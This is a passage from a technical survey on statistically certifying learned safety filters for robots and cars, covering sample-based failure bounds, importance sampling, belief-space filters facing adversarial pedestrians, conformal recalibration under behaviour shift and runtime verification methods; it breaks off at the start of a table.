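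Clusters of failures near the edge of the safe set are especially dangerous, because an efficient task policy tends to drive the robot there. Suppose again that the corridor robot's network overestimates every value by 10 cm. If designers sample speeds between 1 and 3 m/s and gaps of up to 10 m, about 1.1% of the starts in the learned safe set fail. But if the task policy keeps driving towards a person, a switching filter brakes 10 cm too late at every intervention, and the robot hits the person at about 0.6 m/s.

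A low enough ε helps in this example. At 10⁻⁴, the unsafe band could be at most about 1 mm wide, and the robot would touch the person at 6 cm/s. This works only because the error is the same everywhere. If the network's error is confined to a particular kind of encounter, the band can be much wider in those encounters without affecting the average.

Simulating the whole filtered robot, including its task policy, is worthwhile in addition to simulating the fallback alone. The same binomial limit applies, but only for the task policy tested. Feng and colleagues ran such a test on the simulated racing car, starting inside the certified set. Without the filter, the car crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 m on average. With the filter, it never crashed in 25 seconds of driving and covered 187 m on average. This is a large improvement, but 30 runs without a crash show only that the true crash rate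 is at most 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

Designers should also keep a list of the starting states that led to failures. If these states share a feature, such as a third car in the middle, designers can exclude states with that feature from the safe set or certify them separately with their own ε.

### The limit holds for one simulator and one way of drawing starts

A physical robot can fail more often than its certificate allows if its simulator is wrong. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give an example with a car following another car. They computed a safe set assuming the car could brake at 8 m/s². They then simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s², and 0.85% of the starts in the set led to a collision. Most of those starts were in a small region near the edge of the set. Simulating the stronger brakes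 would presumably have shown few or no failures.

Disturbances raise a similar problem. A simulator can draw gusts of wind at random, but the certificate then covers only gusts drawn that way, not the worst gust that could occur. Lin and Bansal leave guarantees against worst-case disturbances to future work. If a trained adversary chooses the disturbances in the simulator, the limit on the failure rate holds only against that adversary.

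People's movements are harder still to predict, because people react to the robot. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) uses conformal prediction inside the filter instead of for checking it afterwards. The method forecasts where nearby pedestrians will go and puts a range around each forecast, and the filter learns to keep the robot outside those ranges. In simulation, this reduced one controller's collisions by 80%. But the guarantee assumes that the robot's actions do not change how the pedestrians move. If people step aside for a robot that hesitates, or walk more boldly in front of one that always stops, the recordings used for calibration no longer reflect how they move.

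The choice of starting states affects ε even with a perfect simulator. Uniform sampling gives a state in the middle of an empty room as much weight as one beside a doorway. If designers know roughly where the robot will be, they can draw starting states from that distribution, and the theorem still holds. But the certificate has to state the distribution, and the designers need to repeat the runs when the robot moves to a different building.

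### Choosing the level after seeing the runs

The binomial limit assumes that the designers fixed the safe set before drawing the sample. In practice, they often calculate ε for many levels and keep the level they like best. Some levels will look good by luck, and picking the best result favours them.

A union bound corrects for this. If each of M levels has a probability β of a wrong limit, the probability that any of them is wrong is at most Mβ. The correction has little effect when β is very small. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, designers can try a thousand levels and that probability is still at most 10⁻¹³.

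When β is larger, correcting for multiple tries raises the required number of runs by a larger factor. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared their method with Lin and Bansal's at β = 0.1. For Lin and Bansal's method, they tried ten levels with each of eight sample sizes and reported, among other results, the lowest of the 80 resulting values of ε. A union bound over 80 tries at β = 0.1 gives no guarantee. Restoring an overall β of 0.1 would require a β of 0.00125 for each try, and so nearly three times as many failure-free runs for the same ε.

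The alternative is to choose the level with one sample and certify it with another. This needs no correction if the designers use the second sample only once. If the set fails and they adjust it and draw a new sample, they get another chance to pass by luck, so they have to multiply β by the number of attempts.

Deglurkar and colleagues let the program choose each starting state based on earlier results. It favours states near the edge of the current safe set, where the network is most likely to be wrong, and redraws the set after every run. The samples are therefore not independent, so they use a different theorem, which gives a tighter bound on the error when the program needed to learn from fewer of the available states. They use a separate conformal step to check the program's predictions of where the errors are.

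The new method was tested on a drone race with 12 state variables, only two of which varied in the simplest tests. It needed at most about 220 runs to certify an error of 10%. The older method's best result out of 80 was 0.3%, with more runs. The 10% also counts safe states that the set wrongly leaves out, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The new method can also give the set any shape, while the older one can only choose among the learned levels. The new method is attractive when each run takes a lot of computation, but a 10% error is far too high for a robot that works near people.

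### From runs to hours

Machine-safety standards set failure rates per hour, so a buyer will want to know what ε means over a working day. If each run lasts 10 seconds, an hour contains 360 runs. The table shows how many failure-free runs designers need to certify each value of ε, and how often the robot could fail at that value.

| ε | β | Runs needed, with no failures | Failures allowed per hour | Average time between failures |
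|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,292 | 3.6 | 17 minutes |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 36,823 | 0.36 | 2.8 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 368,396 | 0.036 | 28 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,684,118 | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |

The last row corresponds to the strict end of performance level d, the natural target for a filter that works like a protective stop. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 360 gives the ε for each run. Since ln(10⁵) is 11.5, the designers need about 4 × 10¹⁰ runs without a failure. A single failure would raise the required number to about 5 × 10¹⁰.

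Most published certificates fall in the upper rows. The first row uses the values of ε and β from *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (September 2026), and the second uses those of Feng and colleagues. Their quadrotor and racing-car runs last only one second, so ε = 10⁻³ would allow 3.6 failures an hour instead of 0.36.

The conversion is crude and could overstate or understate the failure rate. It assumes that the robot begins a new risky encounter every 10 seconds, but a robot that meets somebody once an hour would fail 360 times less often. It also assumes that every encounter starts from a fresh random state, but a robot in a busy corridor may spend most of its day in the states where failures cluster.

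Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to forty billion runs. They add up to 115 million simulated hours, or about 13,000 years. With a simple model of the robot, 10,000 copies of the simulation running at 100 times real speed would finish in about five days. The bigger problem is the simulator, which would have to include everything that could cause a failure even once in ten million hours, such as a wet floor, a loose wheel or a child on a scooter, each at the right frequency. Nobody can confirm that the simulator does this from a few thousand hours with a physical robot.

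### Getting by with fewer runs

Importance sampling draws more starts from the regions where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. Dietrich and colleagues first run a search to find a failure-prone region. They draw a fraction α of the starts from that region and the rest from the normal distribution. Each failure then counts with a weight, the probability density of its start under normal sampling divided by its density under the new scheme. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Since weighted failures no longer follow a binomial distribution, they use a different limit:

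ε = Z + √(2v ln(2/β)/N) + 7w ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the average weighted failure count, v its variance across runs and w the largest possible weight.

In the car-following example, the gap between this limit and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the binomial limit shrank in proportion to 1/√N. The gain was smaller for a 12-variable quadrotor, whose true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs, importance sampling certified a limit of 1.38% and the binomial method 1.43%. The search's estimate of the failure-prone region was inaccurate and left out some of the failures.

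Importance sampling helps most when failures occur and designers want a precise estimate of their rate. If a filter never fails in the sample, the first two terms of the formula are zero and only the third remains. With α = 0.15, that term is nearly three times the binomial limit for the same number of runs, so plain sampling is better for certifying such a filter. Importance sampling is still useful before certification because it finds failures that designers can then remove.

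Other versions are designed for rarer events but remain far from the table's strictest target, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵. The lower end of that range is more than 10,000 times higher than the target, and even an accurate estimate does not certify a limit on the failure rate.

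A proof that covers part of the safe set reduces the number of runs needed. If a verifier proves that a share p of the starting states cannot fail, designers need to sample only the rest, and the limit on the overall failure rate is (1 − p) times the limit they find for those states. Proving 99% of the starting states safe would cut the 4 × 10¹⁰ runs to 4 × 10⁸.

The easiest starts to prove safe are those too far from any obstacle to reach one within the time limit. For Jang and Xiao's quadrotor, these make up 35% of the known safe states in sparse rooms but only 3% in dense ones. Leaving them out of the sample saves few runs, but it makes ε less misleading, since starts that could never fail lower the average failure rate. To save many runs, a verifier must prove harder starts safe too. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* presents a method that can do this where its solver finishes,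 because it proves a limit on the network's error, which can be used to determine which states have a high enough learned value to be safe.

Proof and probability can also be combined without relying on sampled runs. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) splits the inputs of an aircraft collision avoidance network into small cells. A verifier finds all the advice the network could give in each cell, and the method then uses a probabilistic model of the aircraft's motion to bound the risk.

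*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses statistics to account for errors in the model of the robot. Conformal prediction sets a limit on how far the model's forecasts are likely to be from the observed motion at each time step, and a verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks that no state within those limits is unsafe. This addresses the weakest point of the simulated runs, provided the observations come from the physical robot. But the risk of exceeding a limit adds up over time. With a simple union bound, a total risk of 1% over 100 steps leaves only 0.01% for each step. Limits that reliable need at least 10,000 recorded runs and can be too wide for the verifier to prove anything.

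## Certifying a filter that relies on inferred intentions

A belief-space filter uses runtime inference to intervene less than a filter that always assumes the worst case. If a car can infer within a second or two whether someone is on foot or on a Segway, it can safely pass closer to them. Designers can certify such a filter with rollouts, but some rollouts will fail because the car's inference was wrong.

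### Adding the robot's belief to the state

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the filter that Hu certified three years later in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*. The car assigns a probability to each type of person (pedestrian or Segway rider) and to each of nine points along the road's edge that the person may be heading for. These eleven probabilities are the car's belief, and together with the seven physical variables they make up the 18-variable state.

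The filter drops any type whose probability is below a threshold, such as 5%, and guards only against the actions of the remaining types. In the direction a Segway can travel, a pedestrian's velocity ranges from −2 to 2 m/s and a Segway rider's from 0 to 8 m/s. While both types are above the threshold, the filter has to allow for anything from −2 to 8 m/s. Once it drops the Segway rider, it only has to allow for −2 to 2 m/s.

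The value function satisfies almost the same equation as before:

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over a of V(z′) }.

Here z is the physical state x together with the belief, u is the car's control, and a is any action that the belief still allows the person. The next state z′ includes the next belief and positions, so V accounts for what the car is about to learn. The car can keep its speed near someone of unknown type if any dangerous move would reveal that person's type early enough for the car to brake. A dropped type is considered again as soon as its probability rises above the threshold, and V accounts for this in advance.

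Hu and colleagues tested the idea on a five-variable version that they could solve on a grid, running 1,000 trials for each of four controllers. The belief-space controller never failed and finished in 4.7 seconds on average. A controller that guarded against both types throughout also never failed, but took 6.3 seconds. A third controller, which assumed the most likely type was the true one, took 4.5 seconds but failed in 11% of trials. The fourth dropped unlikely types without planning for later changes in the belief, and failed in 3.1% of trials.

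### How a belief can come too late

The car updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each type by the likelihood of its latest observation given that type, then rescales the results to add up to one. Hu and colleagues use a bell curve for the likelihood, centred on the middle of each type's range, which is 0 m/s for a pedestrian and 4 m/s for a Segway rider.

Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the car starts with 50% for each type, and it sees the person moving at 1 m/s. The likelihoods are in the proportion e^(−1/8) = 0.88 for a pedestrian to e^(−9/8) = 0.32 for a Segway rider, so the new probability of a Segway is

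0.5 × 0.32 / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.88) = 27%.

A second observation at 1 m/s lowers the probability that the person is on a Segway to 12%, and a third lowers it to 4.7%. With a threshold of 5%, the filter now ignores every speed above 2 m/s. If the person is in fact on a Segway and rolling slowly, the filter may no longer guard against their next action.

The belief can also take too long to recover. With these numbers, an observed speed of v multiplies the odds of a Segway by e^(v−2). Suppose the rider rolls at 1 m/s for ten observations and then speeds up to 3 m/s. Pedestrians in the model cannot exceed 2 m/s, but the bell curve has no cut-off there, so each observation at 3 m/s multiplies the odds by only 2.7. The probability needs eight of these observations to climb back above 5%. If the car updates ten times a second, the filter's calculation omits the true action for 0.8 seconds, and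 the rider gets 0.8 m further than the filter allowed for. If the rider instead jumps straight to 8 m/s, the belief recovers after two observations, but by then the rider is 1.2 m beyond what the filter allowed for.

With a hard cut-off in the likelihood, the car would identify the rider after a single observation. That is still one step late, and a noisy speed measurement could make the car rule out a real pedestrian.

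People can exploit this. At exactly 2 m/s, both types explain the motion equally well, so the car's belief doesn't change and it must keep guarding against both. Hu found that an opponent trained to cause collisions learned to keep the car's belief close to even. In one of the 2023 trials, the opponent alternated between pedestrian and Segway motions for 4.4 seconds. The car then deliberately steered left, which drew the opponent into a move that only a pedestrian could make, and passed safely on the other side.

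### The Inference Hypothesis

If V is exact, the filter is safe against any opponent, even a deceptive one, under an assumption that Hu and colleagues call the Inference Hypothesis. It requires that, at every step, the belief already give at least the threshold probability to some type that could take the person's next action. This is an assumption about the car's inference, and the person's actions can violate it. For example, if the car has mistaken a Segway rider for a pedestrian, the rider may still move faster than a pedestrian would.

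The example shows how strong the assumption is. No speed up to 2 m/s raises the odds of a Segway there. Once the Segway has been ruled out, V is computed as if it will stay ruled out, because the calculation excludes the faster speeds that would bring it back.

Hu says the hypothesis is likely to fail in practice because the inference may lag behind the person, and designers may choose the action ranges or thresholds badly. A lower threshold keeps each type in the calculation for longer. At zero, the filter never drops any type, so it guards against everything again. The five-variable tests used a threshold of 20%. When Hu and colleagues let the person take actions of types with a probability as low as 5%, the failure rate rose from zero to 3.3%.

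For the full 18-variable state, they trained the value function and the fallback policy with adversarial reinforcement learning. The table gives failure rates over 1,000 trials for the resulting filter and for one trained the same way on the physical state alone, which always guards against both types.

| Simulated person | Physical-state filter | Belief-space filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary held to the hypothesis | 22.3% | 5.7% |
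| Same adversary, free to break it | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Adversary trained without the car's belief | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Person heading for a goal, with random deviations | 5.2% | 0.5% |

Hu's 2026 paper reports the first row's results as safety rates of 94.3% for the belief-space filter and 77.7% for the physical-state filter. The car was also faster with the belief-space filter, running out of time in 0.2% of trials, compared with 62.4% with the physical-state filter. But in the first row, the simulator moved each of the adversary's actions back inside the range that the belief allowed. Without that restriction, the belief-space filter failed more than four times as often as the physical-state filter.

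Training error probably caused the physical-state filter's failures, since the filter never drops a type and the exact five-variable version had no failures.

A car can still avoid a collision after the filter's hypothesis is broken. In one further trial, Hu and colleagues gave the car a prior belief of 92% that the person would not cross, and 1% for each of the other eight goals. With a threshold of 5%, the filter initially ignored every goal that involved crossing. As the person moved, the probability of one of those goals rose above the threshold, so the filter considered it again. At six seconds the person abruptly turned back towards a goal that the filter had dropped, which broke the hypothesis, but the belief updated in time for the car to avoid them. The controller that relied on the most likely goal hit the person at 6.2 seconds, and the one that dropped unlikely goals permanently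 hit them at 6.7 seconds. A single trial is weak evidence of how often such a recovery succeeds.

### Testing inference and safety together

Hu's certification does not assume the Inference Hypothesis. It counts what happens, including the runs in which the hypothesis fails.

The simpler of Hu's two procedures applies Lin and Bansal's method directly to the 18-variable state. It draws starting states, each with its own starting belief, from the set where V ≥ δ, and simulates ten seconds of driving from each with the filter, the task policy and a trained adversary. With δ = 0.1, 438 of 20,000 runs failed. At a confidence parameter of β = 10⁻⁵, this certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34%.

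In 475 of those runs, the adversary at some point took an action outside the range that the belief allowed. Of these, 338 (71%) ended in failure, compared with 0.5% of the other 19,525 runs. Raising δ to 0.7 increases the certified safety rate to 98.7%, but it shrinks the safe set even where the car infers people's intentions correctly.

Hu therefore looks for the starts from which inference is likely to go wrong. An inference score h takes a state, including the belief, and returns a negative number if it predicts that inference will fail at some point in the run. The trusted inference region is the set of states that pass both checks:

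V(z) ≥ δ and h(z) ≥ 0.

To get the score, Hu trained a classifier on a million random starts, each labelled by a simulated run. On 200,000 further starts, it rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%. Modern trajectory predictors output confidence estimates, and Hu suggests designers could build a score from those instead.

The Joint Inference-Safety Test then repeats the direct procedure with starts drawn from the trusted inference region. By Hu's theorem, the binomial limit also applies to this region, so with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of its starts lead to failure. Certification takes the same number of runs as before, although training the classifier took many more.

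| | Direct certification | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures | 438 | 107 |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Failures with correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| Certified safety rate | 97.34% | 99.21% |
| Certified limit on violations | 2.66% | 0.79% |

At the same δ, the joint test's certified violation rate is less than a third of direct certification's. Direct certification can match that rate only with a much higher δ, and Hu reports that the filter then rejects far more encounters. At low and moderate δ, the joint test's certified safety rate was consistently one to two percentage points higher.

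On the road, the car checks at the start of an encounter whether its state lies in the trusted inference region. If it does, the filter runs normally for the ten seconds the certificate covers. If not, the car must not rely on the filter. A driver-assistance system would hand control back to the driver, and another robot could switch to a more cautious filter certified for that state. Hu notes that the car can repeat the check during longer encounters, though the 0.79% does not automatically apply to each repeat.

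### What the score contributes

The theorem holds even if the score is wrong, because the score only selects the starts and the evidence for safety comes from the runs. If the classifier accepts a start from which inference later fails, the run still counts, and any collision adds to k. That happened in 101 of the 107 failures. A score that accepted starts at random would also give a valid certificate, with a violation rate close to the direct one. Designers must fix the score, like the level δ, before they draw the certification sample.

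The fall in failures with correct inference, from 100 to 6, is harder to explain. If the classifier removed only starts with bad inference, about 100 of these failures should have remained, because the filter had not changed. So the classifier seems to also reject starts that are hard for the filter. Perhaps these are often the same starts, because when a person is already close, the car has little time to identify them and little room to avoid them.

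This makes the region safer, but it also means part of the improvement has little to do with inference. If the 100 failures had stayed, the joint test would have recorded about 200 failures instead of 107, and the certified limit would have been about 1.3%. A score based on a predictor's confidence might miss these starts, so designers who use one may not get Hu's full improvement.

The classifier's rejection rate may be lower than 4.67% inside the learned safe set. Inference failed in 2.4% of the direct certification runs, so a classifier that rejected 4.67% of the same kind of starts would misclassify at least 2.3% of those starts. The classifier's measured error was only 0.92%. Its test set must therefore have contained a larger share of difficult starts than the certification sample, possibly because it was not limited to the learned safe set.

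Although only 4.67% of encounters are rejected, they matter to the overall risk. The accepted encounters contribute at most 0.75 percentage points. To keep the total below 1%, whatever takes over in the rejected encounters, which are likely to be the hardest, could fail in only about 5% of them. If it failed in 41%, the total would be 2.66%, the same as with direct certification.

Hu expects the joint test to help most where wrong inference causes most failures, as it did under direct certification (77%). Designers can check this first with a conformal test of the inference alone. If inference fails often, the region will be small and the car will reject many encounters.

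### One opponent, in one simulator

Hu acknowledges that the certificate holds only for the one opponent policy used in the runs, and that this policy only approximates the worst case. Hu argues that the policy is trained to exploit the car's weaknesses and so leads to unusually dangerous encounters. A less aggressive person should cause no more failures, and probably fewer.

The 2023 results support this for ordinary behaviour. The belief-space filter failed in 0.5% of trials with a person who was simply heading for a goal. It failed in 5.7% of trials with an adversary confined to the range of actions that the belief allowed, and in 36.4% when the same adversary could act outside that range. In the certification runs, the adversary acted outside the range just 2.4% of the time. An opponent that deliberately did so more often could cause many more failures than the certificate permits. So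 could an ordinary person whose behaviour fell outside the range more often, such as a delivery rider who dawdles along the kerb and then darts across.

Hu's results all come from simulation, where the classifier, the certificate and the trials use the same model of people. The simulated car is also given the person's position, which a real car has to estimate from its cameras. Hu and colleagues had already run a version of the filter with a Transformer that predicts 64 possible trajectories, for a total of 200 state variables, but only in a few driving scenes. Hu has not yet certified a filter that uses this kind of inference.

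### When people change their behaviour because of the filter

Hu also assumes that the actions of the car and the person do not change the distribution of encounters. This matters less for the simulated adversary, because the filter is running in every certification run and the count already includes the adversary's reactions to it. It matters more for real people, who may react differently from the adversary, and when the filter is later changed. For example, a higher δ makes the car brake earlier, and pedestrians may grow bolder in response. Statisticians call this interaction-driven distribution shift.

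Hu names two methods as possible ways forward. Both put a safety margin around the predicted path of each person or vehicle and recalibrate the margin as behaviour changes.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate the margin repeatedly until the behaviour settles. In each round, the robot drives with the current margin, records how far other agents stray from their predicted paths, and adjusts the margin. They prove that this process converges if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next one. In simulations with three vehicles, the true position should have fallen outside the predicted region at most 10% of the time. It did so 40.4% of the time after one calibration and 11.0% after four rounds, or 7.1% after four rounds if they also retrained the predictor.

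With two vehicles, the single calibration erred in the opposite direction. The true position was outside the region only 0.3% of the time, against a permitted 15%, and the car was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. Ignoring people's reactions can therefore make a filter either unsafe or too cautious. The method's own guarantee, however, applies only once the behaviour has settled. In the three-vehicle case, Binny and Dixit found that the margins started to change again if they ran more rounds without retraining the predictor.

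The second method gives a guarantee in every round. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for how strongly people could react to the next change. Let r be the current margin, q the margin that the latest data call for, and κ the most by which people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. The next margin r′ must satisfy

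r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

When q is smaller than r and κ is below one, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a test with six quadrotors, the starting margin r was 8 m, the margin q calculated from the first data was about 1.3 m, and κ was 0.6. The formula gives (1.3 + 4.8)/1.6, or about 3.8 m. Ordinary recalibration would have cut the margin to 1.3 m immediately, based on data about how the others behave towards a drone that keeps an 8 m margin. After five rounds, the margin had fallen to about 1 m.

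Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian, with a predicted region meant to contain the pedestrian's path 90% of the time. With the allowance, the region met that target, and the margin settled at about 0.78 m. Without it, the region contained almost none of the paths in the early rounds. A margin calibrated once at about 0.54 m and never updated had the same problem throughout. The guarantee requires a known limit on how strongly people react. Designers can estimate this limit from data, but too low an estimate would invalidate the guarantee.

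The same problem affects control barrier functions. Designers can measure the errors of a learned motion model, calibrate a margin for them and add it to the barrier condition, but the margin changes how the robot moves and therefore which errors it encounters. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model predicts the opposite of the control's actual effect. The controller that collects the data happens to push the state away from danger, so every calibration run is safe. The filter then relies on the model and pushes the state out of the safe set, and a larger margin makes it push harder.

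Robot teams are an easier case than people, because designers know how each robot will react. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) calculates such a limit for drones carrying a load together, using the drones' own control rules. In a separate simulation of ground robots and drones moving in formation, the method kept the errors within the margins in more than 90% of missions, as intended. Without the allowance for the robots' reactions, the share fell below 90% and more robots hit obstacles.

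Another approach is to reweight old data by how much more or less likely each run would be under the new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to compute in high-dimensional spaces, which has limited the use of such methods in practice. A ten-second encounter described by Hu's 18 variables is high-dimensional, so its weights would be hard to compute.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) describes the strength of the reaction by a number L, which limits how much the data can shift for a given change in the predictor. If L is one or more, no procedure with a finite amount of data can guarantee useful predictions in every such environment. When L is below one, the amount of data required grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it is four times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 0.9. This is a worst-case result,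 and a particular road may be easier. But designers would have to show that it is, and nobody can determine L by inspecting a pedestrian's control rules.

None of these methods yet certifies a belief-space filter. Repeating the joint test after every change could fill this gap, but the people in the test would have to react as real people do. The test is easy to repeat in simulation, but the simulated reactions may not be realistic. On a real road, 20,000 ten-second encounters would take about 56 hours of continuous interaction, and at the rate Hu measured, the car would hit somebody or leave the road in about 107 of them.

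## Verifying during operation, and what to do when a check fails

A proof made before deployment has to cover every state the robot might visit, but any one run passes through very few of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) shows how large the difference is. A grid over six state variables with 100 points along each axis has a trillion points, while a path as long as one axis needs about 100 at the same spacing.

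Some facts also become available only while the robot runs. Nobody can list every image a camera might produce, but a verifier can analyse the latest image and all the images that differ slightly from it. But a runtime check can fail when the robot is already moving, so it matters how much time is left to respond.

### Bounding the state estimate

So far, the corridor robot has known its distance from the person. In practice, a network might estimate that distance from a camera image, and an attacker can shift the estimate by slightly altering the pixels. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) runs bound propagation on the estimator at every control step to bound the estimate over all images whose pixels differ from the current one by at most a set amount. It then widens these bounds by the estimator's ordinary error, which engineers measure beforehand, to produce a box that contains the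 true state.

The filter passes an action only if it leads to V ≥ 0 from every state in the box, under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the control with the highest worst-case V. Suppose the corridor robot is moving at 3 m/s and the network estimates the gap at 2.8 m. If altered pixels could account for 0.3 m of error and ordinary error for 0.2 m, the person may be only 2.3 m away. A filter that used only the estimate would let the robot continue for another 0.1 s. GUARDIAN would brake now, because continuing could leave a gap of 2 m when the robot needs 2.25 m.

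Rober and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and estimates its position on the runway from 8-by-16-pixel images. An attack on the images drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, but with the filter it stayed on. They simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the bounds, and all stayed on the runway. For about 3 m, part of the box lay outside the safe set. The filter commanded the hardest possible right turn, which was the correct response for every endangered state in the box.

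They prove that a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there if two conditions hold. First, near the edge of the safe set, a single direction of control must help in all neighbouring states. Engineers can check this in advance. Second, the box must be small enough that all the endangered states in it need the same direction. Engineers can check this only at runtime. If the box stretched from one edge of the runway to the other, a hard right turn would help in some states and cause a failure in others.

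When the check passes, the next state is certain to be in the safe set. When it fails and both conditions hold, the filter's own control still keeps the vehicle in the safe set, so there is enough time to act. But the size of the box depends on the latest image, and if the box is too large, the guarantee is lost without warning. The guarantee is also lost without warning if an attack changes the pixels by more than the set amount.

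GUARDIAN also needs V computed on a grid, and the theorem covers only one control input. Rober and colleagues handled a vehicle with two inputs by treating each direction separately. The vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The boxes grew where the landmarks' layout made this estimate easier to corrupt, and the filter became more conservative.

### Checking the barrier along the path

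Henzinger and colleagues check a barrier function during operation. Their monitor requires only the limits on the task policy's commands, not the policy itself. At each observation, it computes a region containing every state the robot could reach within a chosen look-ahead time. If that region contains no failures, the check passes.

If the region within the robot's reach contains failures, the monitor looks for the edge of the safe set between the robot and a failure. The barrier is a ReLU network, and the barrier condition becomes a set of linear inequalities on each of its linear pieces. The monitor checks the piece where it found the edge, then neighbouring pieces, until it has covered the part of the edge within reach. If any piece violates the condition, the monitor triggers the fallback.

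Designers choose the warning time. If the fallback takes time h, the monitor must look ahead by h plus two observation intervals, because each result has to remain valid until the next check finishes. The corridor robot takes 1.5 s to stop from 3 m/s, so with observations every 0.1 s its monitor must look 1.7 s ahead. If a check fails, the previous passed check still guarantees that the barrier condition holds along the path for at least the next 1.5 s, which gives the robot time to stop.

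The monitor was tested on a satellite approaching another satellite, a problem with six state variables. An offline verifier took 50 s and 253 s to prove two small barrier networks valid, but it had not finished after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor found violations in this larger network. It raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs with a look-ahead of 4 s, and in 164 with a look-ahead of 20 s.

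An alarm means the barrier condition fails somewhere the satellite could go, although it may never go there. Looking further ahead therefore gives more warning but causes more unnecessary interventions. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that checks can take longer near the edge of the safe set, where there are more pieces to examine, and that the fallback may act too late if the robot is already about to leave that set.

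### Extending a coarse certificate

A statistical certificate can also be extended during operation. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, in which one drone has to overtake another before a gate while avoiding the air the other drone pushes down.

Before the race, their program simulates 158 pairs of nearby starting states and records how far the two runs in each pair drift apart. It lowers the safety margins to allow for the largest drift, and the states whose margins remain positive form a coarse safe set. This takes less than a second, but the set leaves out many states from which the learned policy would succeed.

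When the drone is outside this set, the program forms a ball around the nearest point on the set's edge and simulates 158 runs from random states in the ball. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the failed starting state closest to the centre, then draws a new sample. It accepts the ball once every run in a sample succeeds. The drone keeps following the learned policy if its state is inside the accepted ball.

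The stated guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 10% of starts drawn from the ball fail. This is cautious for a ball fixed in advance, since 158 successful runs give a binomial limit of about 4.3%. But each new sample gives the ball another chance to pass by luck, and Smith and colleagues leave certifying the whole procedure to future work. The figure is also an average over the ball, so the drone's own state could be one of those that fail.

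By the time a check fails, the drone is already outside every certified region. A planner then tries to steer it back, without a guarantee of success. The drone was in this recovery mode for 38% of the steps in the timing test. Even so, the combined system succeeded more often across 500 starts than every alternative tested, so the certificates seem to help in deciding when to trust the learned policy.

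### Adjusting the threshold from observed errors

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi), which compares the filter's predictions with later observations, rather than verifying the network, and makes the filter stricter when the predictions were too optimistic.

At each step, the network gives the chosen action a value Q. The next observation allows the filter to calculate a second value R for the same action. The error is Q − R if Q was higher, and zero otherwise. From its record of past errors, the filter picks a margin q large enough to cover all but a share a of them. It passes the task policy's next action only if

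Q ≥ q + γδ + (1 − γ)g,

where g is the present safety margin, γ the discount factor used in training and δ the lowest acceptable value for the next state.

The share a changes after every step. With the settings Huriot and colleagues used for a simulated car, a starts at 0.2, falls by 0.04 after a miss (an error that exceeded the margin) and rises by 0.01 otherwise. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row reduce a to zero, which makes q infinite and forces the filter to use the fallback policy.

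This rule guarantees that over T steps, the share of misses is at most 0.2 + 17/T. The limit is 21.7% after 1,000 steps but 37% after 100, and the misses could all occur while the robot is close to a person. The guarantee does not apply to any particular step, so an action can pass the check and still be unsafe, and there is no guaranteed minimum warning time when a check fails.

In a driving simulation with runs of 1,000 steps, a vehicle using a filter with a fixed threshold spent an average of 140 steps in states that the filter's network rated as unsafe. ACoFi reduced this to between 20 and 54 steps, depending on the target miss rate. But these counts rely on the network's own ratings, which may be wrong.

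*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how the method can fail. A simulated car enters a slippery area where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. Q and R both come from networks trained on the old motion, so they can agree with each other while both are wrong. The measured error stayed at zero for several steps, the threshold did not adapt, and the car hit an obstacle.

The next table compares the four methods' average computing times, which were measured on different computers. ACoFi's time comes from Cao and Bansal's tests on a physical robot arm.

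| Method | Test | Time per step | Control interval |
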